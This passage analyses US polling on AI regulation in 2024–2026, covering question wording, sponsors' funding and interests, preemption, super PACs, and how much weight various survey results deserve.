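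The USC result is more extreme than it first appears, because it includes only people who chose the lowest answer. In YouGov's survey, 21% chose "not at all" for technology companies, 50 points fewer. Some of the gap may be due to USC's question, which used the less friendly name "big tech", set a higher standard (acting in society's best interest rather than responsible use) and concerned data centres, which are unpopular. The scale may matter too, because people with serious doubts must all choose the same answer if only one is negative, but can split between two. In the USC survey, 59% also did not trust the national government at all on data centres, compared with 29% who gave that answer about the government in YouGov's survey.

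Polls differ even on whether Americans distrust technology companies or the government more. YouGov and Pew found more distrust of the government, while USC found the opposite. A claim that Americans trust one less than the other therefore needs to include the question the poll asked.

YouGov's questions on regulation give a cleaner estimate of how much the name alone affects answers. In the March survey, with the same answer scale, 79% wanted more regulation of "artificial intelligence" and 53% wanted more regulation of "technology". A few weeks earlier, 67% wanted more regulation of "technology companies". Anyone using a poll about the technology industry as evidence of opinion on AI, or the reverse, could be off by 10 or 20 points.

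People can also have a low opinion of AI companies and still think they do something useful. In the CBS poll, 78% said the companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Most of these surveys don't define AI for respondents. In November 2021, Pew Research Center told them that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how the growing use of such programs made them feel. It later dropped the definition. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% with the definition in 2021 and 38% without it in December 2022. It rose to 52% by summer 2023 and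 was 52% again in June 2026.

Removing the definition made no visible difference, but the jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people's idea of AI probably moved from speech recognition to chatbots. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March still defines AI in one question, and its examples are creating text and images and making decisions.

People mostly associate AI with harms that SB 1047 did not address. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. For job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to damage personal privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment. Someone with these worries could think the government does too little about AI without having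 any view on safety tests for the largest models.

Many people also worry about catastrophe, though the number depends heavily on wording. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In YouGov's survey on technology, 40% were at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac named AI, asked about a possible threat rather than actual extinction, and polled after the warnings about rogue agents, so a much higher figure is to be expected. Its respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

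### Whether support survives the details

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a more demanding test of support. Its surveys brief respondents on specific proposals and present arguments for and against them. Experts from each side of the debate review the material for accuracy and balance. The program surveyed 3,610 registered voters in 2024 and 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the later results.

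In 2025, between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating AI in important decisions convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. The arguments for regulation convinced 77% to 84%, so at least 36% of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Yet after considering the arguments, 79% supported making such AI programs pass a government test before use (81% in 2024), and 78% supported government audits of programs already in use (77% in 2024). Requiring companies to disclose training data to the government on request had 74% support. Republicans were as favourable as Democrats.

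This is decent evidence that support does not depend on people overlooking the usual objections. It doesn't bear directly on rules for catastrophic risks, because the tests and audits would check AI used in decisions such as hiring, loans and health care for bias, legal violations and security flaws. The sample is also limited because it came from opt-in panels with a response rate of 7.9%. If some respondents tended to agree with whatever they read, that would raise both approval of the arguments on each side and final support, but it would not explain why the arguments for regulation did better. The survey had no comparison group that didn't see the arguments, so it can't show how many people changed their minds because of them.

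The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) comes closer to general AI safety than the program's earlier work. In its February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults, 80% favoured a federal agency to monitor AI, anticipate problems and enforce regulation, and 77% favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI programs. Support for pre-use tests was 78%, almost the same as before. However, the release does not mention opposing arguments for these questions, so the 2025 survey remains the better check. The description of the agency also leaves open how strict its rules would be and who would pay for them, and details of this kind divided opinion on SB 1047.

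### How much the issue matters to voters

Large majorities can support regulation when asked but care more about other issues. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that a growing share of Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but that AI still ranked behind issues like inflation and the economy.

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents were rating goals for AI policy and could call any number of them important, so their answers show what they want from AI policy but not whether they would put it ahead of the cost of living.

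Voters also have no strong preference between the parties on the issue. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. For its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share giving that answer for any of the eight.

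Data centres may be an exception. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to building them in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The same people's views on whether the government was doing enough about AI barely changed.

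## Who pays for AI polls, and polls on the industry's political influence

The organisation that pays for a poll can affect it by choosing what to ask, wording the questions to its advantage, or publishing only the results it likes. Readers can spot loaded wording in a topline, but they can't see which questions the sponsor left out or which results it withheld.

### AIPI's aims and money

AIPI ran or co-wrote four of the seven SB 1047 polls. In its September 2024 release, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to fill that role. It also planned to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI now describes itself on its website as an independent research organisation. Its founder and director, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate non-profit that lobbies.

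Much of AIPI's known funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $1,635,000 for AIPI. It also lists $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047.

In a 2026 fundraising appeal, AIPI said it had received about $2.3 million from the fund over the previous 12 months, but the two grants it listed add up to $1.635 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $1.12 million that AIPI's charitable arm spent in 2025. AIPI planned to spend about a quarter of its $3.87 million budget for 2026 on polling, research and events.

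These grants came after the SB 1047 polls, and AIPI's 2024 release lists no donors, so the grants are not evidence of who paid for those polls. The stated aims, however, date from 2024.

### Sponsors with ties to the industry

TechNet, the trade association that opposed SB 1047, commissions polls from Morning Consult. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns on state policy, paid for a poll of 1,170 likely voters in February 2025. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, runs the venture capital firm 8VC and could gain financially if AI companies faced fewer rules.

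The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* shows how a sponsor can steer a poll by choosing its topics. In four of the 18 questions, the institute asked whether it should be easier or more difficult for companies to develop AI for a good purpose, such as curing rare diseases or making groceries cheaper. Few people would want that to be more difficult. Other questions covered misuse by criminals and foreign countries, but the institute didn't ask whether companies should have to test their systems before release. It did ask one plain question about whether government regulation should increase or decrease.

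Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, also has industry ties. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it to help the United States stay ahead of China in technology. Despite the group's interest in rapid progress, 80% of Gallup's respondents chose safety rules over faster development.

### Polls on preemption

Supporters and opponents have both commissioned polls on preemption, a federal law or rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, hired Echelon Insights to run a poll in May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state rules. The group published the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

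Two more polls came out of the fight over a similar bill that November, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) and *National AI Toplines* (2025) from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. In December, Morning Consult polled voters again, this time for Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies (Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll*, 2025). AIPI's June 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), included a question on preemption.

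| Sponsor and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | A ten-year ban on state AI rules in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| TechNet, 22–24 November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | A single national policy, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% allowed, 35% not allowed |
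| Tech Oversight, 17–19 December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | State laws to address local needs, or a ban to avoid a patchwork | 57% state laws, 24% ban |
| AIPI, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Bar state laws, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16% bar, 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely |

TechNet's interviews ended on the day Demand Progress's began, so a change in opinion can't explain the difference between them. TechNet made voters choose between one national policy and 50 state ones, with no "not sure" option and no way to ask for both. Demand Progress offered both in a later question, and 53% chose a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single national standard with no additions. If the two samples were comparable, at least 37% of voters would have picked TechNet's national policy but not chosen to stop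 states from going further.

TechNet asked its question twice, and each respondent answered 12 others in between. Most of these argued for national rules, for instance by saying that a fragmented system would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China". Only one included an argument for leaving the matter to states. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet put the second figure at the top of its summary. The increase was small given how one-sided the questions were, which suggests that most people were fairly settled between the two options offered.

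The summary also changed the wording of a question. According to TechNet, 68% of voters think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement they agreed with said "national security standards". A voter could easily agree with that statement and still want their state to regulate chatbots.

Opponents of preemption also used loaded questions. Common Sense Media reported that 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", while 59% opposed the ban when asked about the budget bill. Demand Progress found that 57% of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. It then told them that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and 71% wanted their party's leaders to oppose it.

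AIPI's three options were fairer, but its summary is open to dispute. AIPI adds the 50% who would let states act until Congress does to the 20% who would let them act indefinitely, and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as correctly add the 50% to the 16% who would bar state laws now, and conclude that 66% would leave AI to Congress once it had passed a law.

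Voters' views on state laws after Congress acts are less clear. When Demand Progress asked about a federal minimum standard, 56% said it would make sense to let states add to it, and 31% said it would make sense to stop them. The words "minimum" and "if they want to" in the question probably raised support for letting states add to the standard.

### AIPI's June 2026 survey

In most of AIPI's June survey, people chose between two approaches to the most advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

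According to AIPI, most questions paired each option with its strongest objection. But "no regulation" is easy to beat, particularly when the argument for standards includes biological weapons and AI escaping human control. Milder alternatives drew more support, but respondents still preferred required government review of models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Across eight framings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. AIPI published that range and the wording of every question, which few sponsors do.

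In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative. Given a choice between a ban and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety and security rules and help for displaced workers.

AIPI's highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements, which tend to inflate support. In response to statements that mentioned no drawbacks, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

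One AIPI heading overstates Republican support for oversight. It says every measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but AIPI reports elsewhere that only 61% favour government-led safety standards.

Support for a ban was 15 points lower in an AIPI poll 17 months earlier, but the two questions may not be comparable. In January 2025, 48% chose a ban over no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The 2026 question described a temporary ban that would end once research had proved the systems safe. Transformer's account of the earlier question mentions no such limit, and a temporary ban is easier to support.

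### The argument about China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, tested this argument in 2024. At first, 66% of respondents wanted policies that limited rapid AI development and 19% wanted policies that allowed it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for allowing rapid development rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits.

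The argument persuaded some respondents, but they had just heard only one side, so the 33% is closer to a best case for supporters of speed than to a forecast.

In April 2026, Change Research, a firm that works mainly for progressive clients, polled 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. The two results agree fairly well, though the pollsters are on opposite sides of politics.

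### Blue Rose and its critics

The sharpest public attack on an AI poll since SB 1047 targeted Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that tests messages for Democrats. Blue Rose argued that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system "already rigged for the elite". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the deck a Democratic messaging document. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the deck of false choices, emotional language and selective presentation.

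ITIF's best evidence is on the final slide of results, where Blue Rose presents the script of a political video. The script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose gives no source for this figure, and ITIF is right to object to it. The slide also reports how much videos on different topics increased support for Democrats, which is campaign research.

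The charge of false choices is only partly fair. Blue Rose asked whether the government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, or to incentives for technology companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Respondents favoured helping workers by 58% to 20%. When ITIF quoted the question, it cut the best argument for the companies, that incentives would help America outcompete the rest of the world, as well as the new jobs and health care that workers would get. The full question still leans towards the workers, but less crudely than the quotation suggests.

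ITIF also complained that talk of a rigged economy primed respondents before Blue Rose measured their views. The 64% who called America rigged did so in a December 2025 survey, in answer to a question that offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative and did not mention AI. Blue Rose asked about AI in separate surveys in January and March. This separation undermines the complaint about priming, but it also weakens Blue Rose's main claim, because people can call the economy rigged without blaming AI. Blue Rose used the 64% figure again in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a deck for the climate coalition America Is All In.

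ITIF's charge of selective presentation is mostly wrong. It accused Blue Rose of burying an even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future development (44% to 41%) and leading with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Blue Rose put both figures on the same slide, under a heading saying Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI", and included neither in its opening summary. ITIF itself left out another result from that slide, that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

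Blue Rose does not seem to have replied publicly. Its affordability deck names no client, so readers can't tell whether anyone commissioned it. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Its article on Blue Rose does not mention them, though some of these companies would presumably pay the tax on AI profits that Blue Rose tested.

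### Influence, lobbying and super PACs

Most of the polls that ask directly about the industry's political power come from its critics. Demand Progress found that 78% of likely voters thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, while 6% thought they had too little. The poll did not offer "about right" as an answer. When Tech Oversight asked whether tech companies had too much influence in Washington, 61% said yes and 19% said no. Satisfied people could answer no to this second question, so 61% is probably the better estimate, though it covers more than AI.

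"Influence" can mean lobbying, donations or simply access to the president, and neither sponsor said which it meant. Tech Oversight also asked about a White House dinner for technology executives. Forty-two percent said such events let companies exert undue influence, and 35% said they let policymakers hear industry's concerns. The critical view led by 7 points, compared with 42 points on the general question. People seem to object to the industry's influence more when asked about it in general than when the question includes an ordinary explanation for it.

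Campaign money became a larger issue in 2026 because of super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit but may not give money to candidates. The largest pro-industry super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Before the midterm elections, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted more than $29 million in direct spending on candidates by pro-industry groups.

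Politico tested the effect of such backing in an April poll, reported in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas that voters don't fully support* (2026). In hypothetical contests, voters were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules. In September, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Neither organisation was campaigning on AI, so these results are better evidence than the advocacy groups' figures. But the questions made AI the main thing voters knew about a candidate. In a real election, voters weigh many other issues, and Blue Rose ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance in its March deck, although it was rising fastest.

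Super PACs pay for polls too. In March 2026, two of them released poll results on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future was spending heavily against Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that Bores led with 20% in the poll from Public First Action, which supported him and received money from Anthropic. He had 11% in the poll from Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival candidate's poll also put him at 11%, so Public First Action's figure looks like the outlier.

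Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had 19% in Public First's poll and 6% in Leading the Future's. The candidates campaigned for three months between the polls and the vote, so Bores's defeat doesn't show which poll was more accurate in March.

### Whether the sponsor predicts the result

On broad questions, knowing who paid for a poll does little to predict its results. Demand Progress found that 70% of likely voters did not trust AI companies to prioritise safety adequately. This is within the range that independent surveys found, higher than Pew's 59% but almost the same as USC's 71%. Demand Progress also found that 68% worried more about too little AI regulation than too much, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% said the government had done too little. The Demand Progress respondents were evenly divided on regulating business in general, with 45% worried about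 too much and 44% about too little, so a general preference for regulation does not by itself explain their views on AI.

AIPI's figures are not unusually high either. Its 78% for mandatory standards is lower than the 86% the Quinnipiac University Poll found for independent safety standards, although Quinnipiac didn't ask people to choose between two policies.

AIPI's description of partisan differences is harder to reconcile with independent results. It calls them "negligible" because Democrats and Republicans were only 5 points apart on mandatory standards. In Annenberg's winter survey, 77% of Democrats but 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Annenberg was in effect asking people to judge a Republican administration, which widens the gap, while AIPI mostly asked about measures in general terms. Both findings can be accurate, but a reader who saw only AIPI's would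 expect less conflict over an actual law.

The sponsor matters much more when a poll concerns a particular law or a choice between levels of government. The Chamber found 28% support for SB 1047, while AIPI found 65% in the same month. On preemption, Morning Consult found 71% support for a single national policy in a poll paid for by TechNet, and 24% support for banning state laws in one paid for by Tech Oversight. Because the same firm ran both polls, most differences in sampling are ruled out, which leaves the questions as the explanation for the gap. People have views on whether AI needs rules, but few have thought about which level of government should write them.

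A sponsor with a strong position can still try to be fair. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has warned against preemption, tried to word its survey as neutrally as possible. The institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that several respondents complained the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry. Accusations of bias, whether from respondents or think tanks, are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

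These comparisons cover only polls that sponsors chose to publish. If a group ran five identical polls, each with a margin of error of ±4.2 points, and released only the most favourable, chance alone would make the published figure about 2.5 points too high on average. Selecting among different questions could distort the result far more, since AIPI's eight framings of federal oversight were up to 19 points apart. AIPI published all eight, but a sponsor that released only the most favourable would mislead readers, even though the survey was real and the topline accurate for that question.
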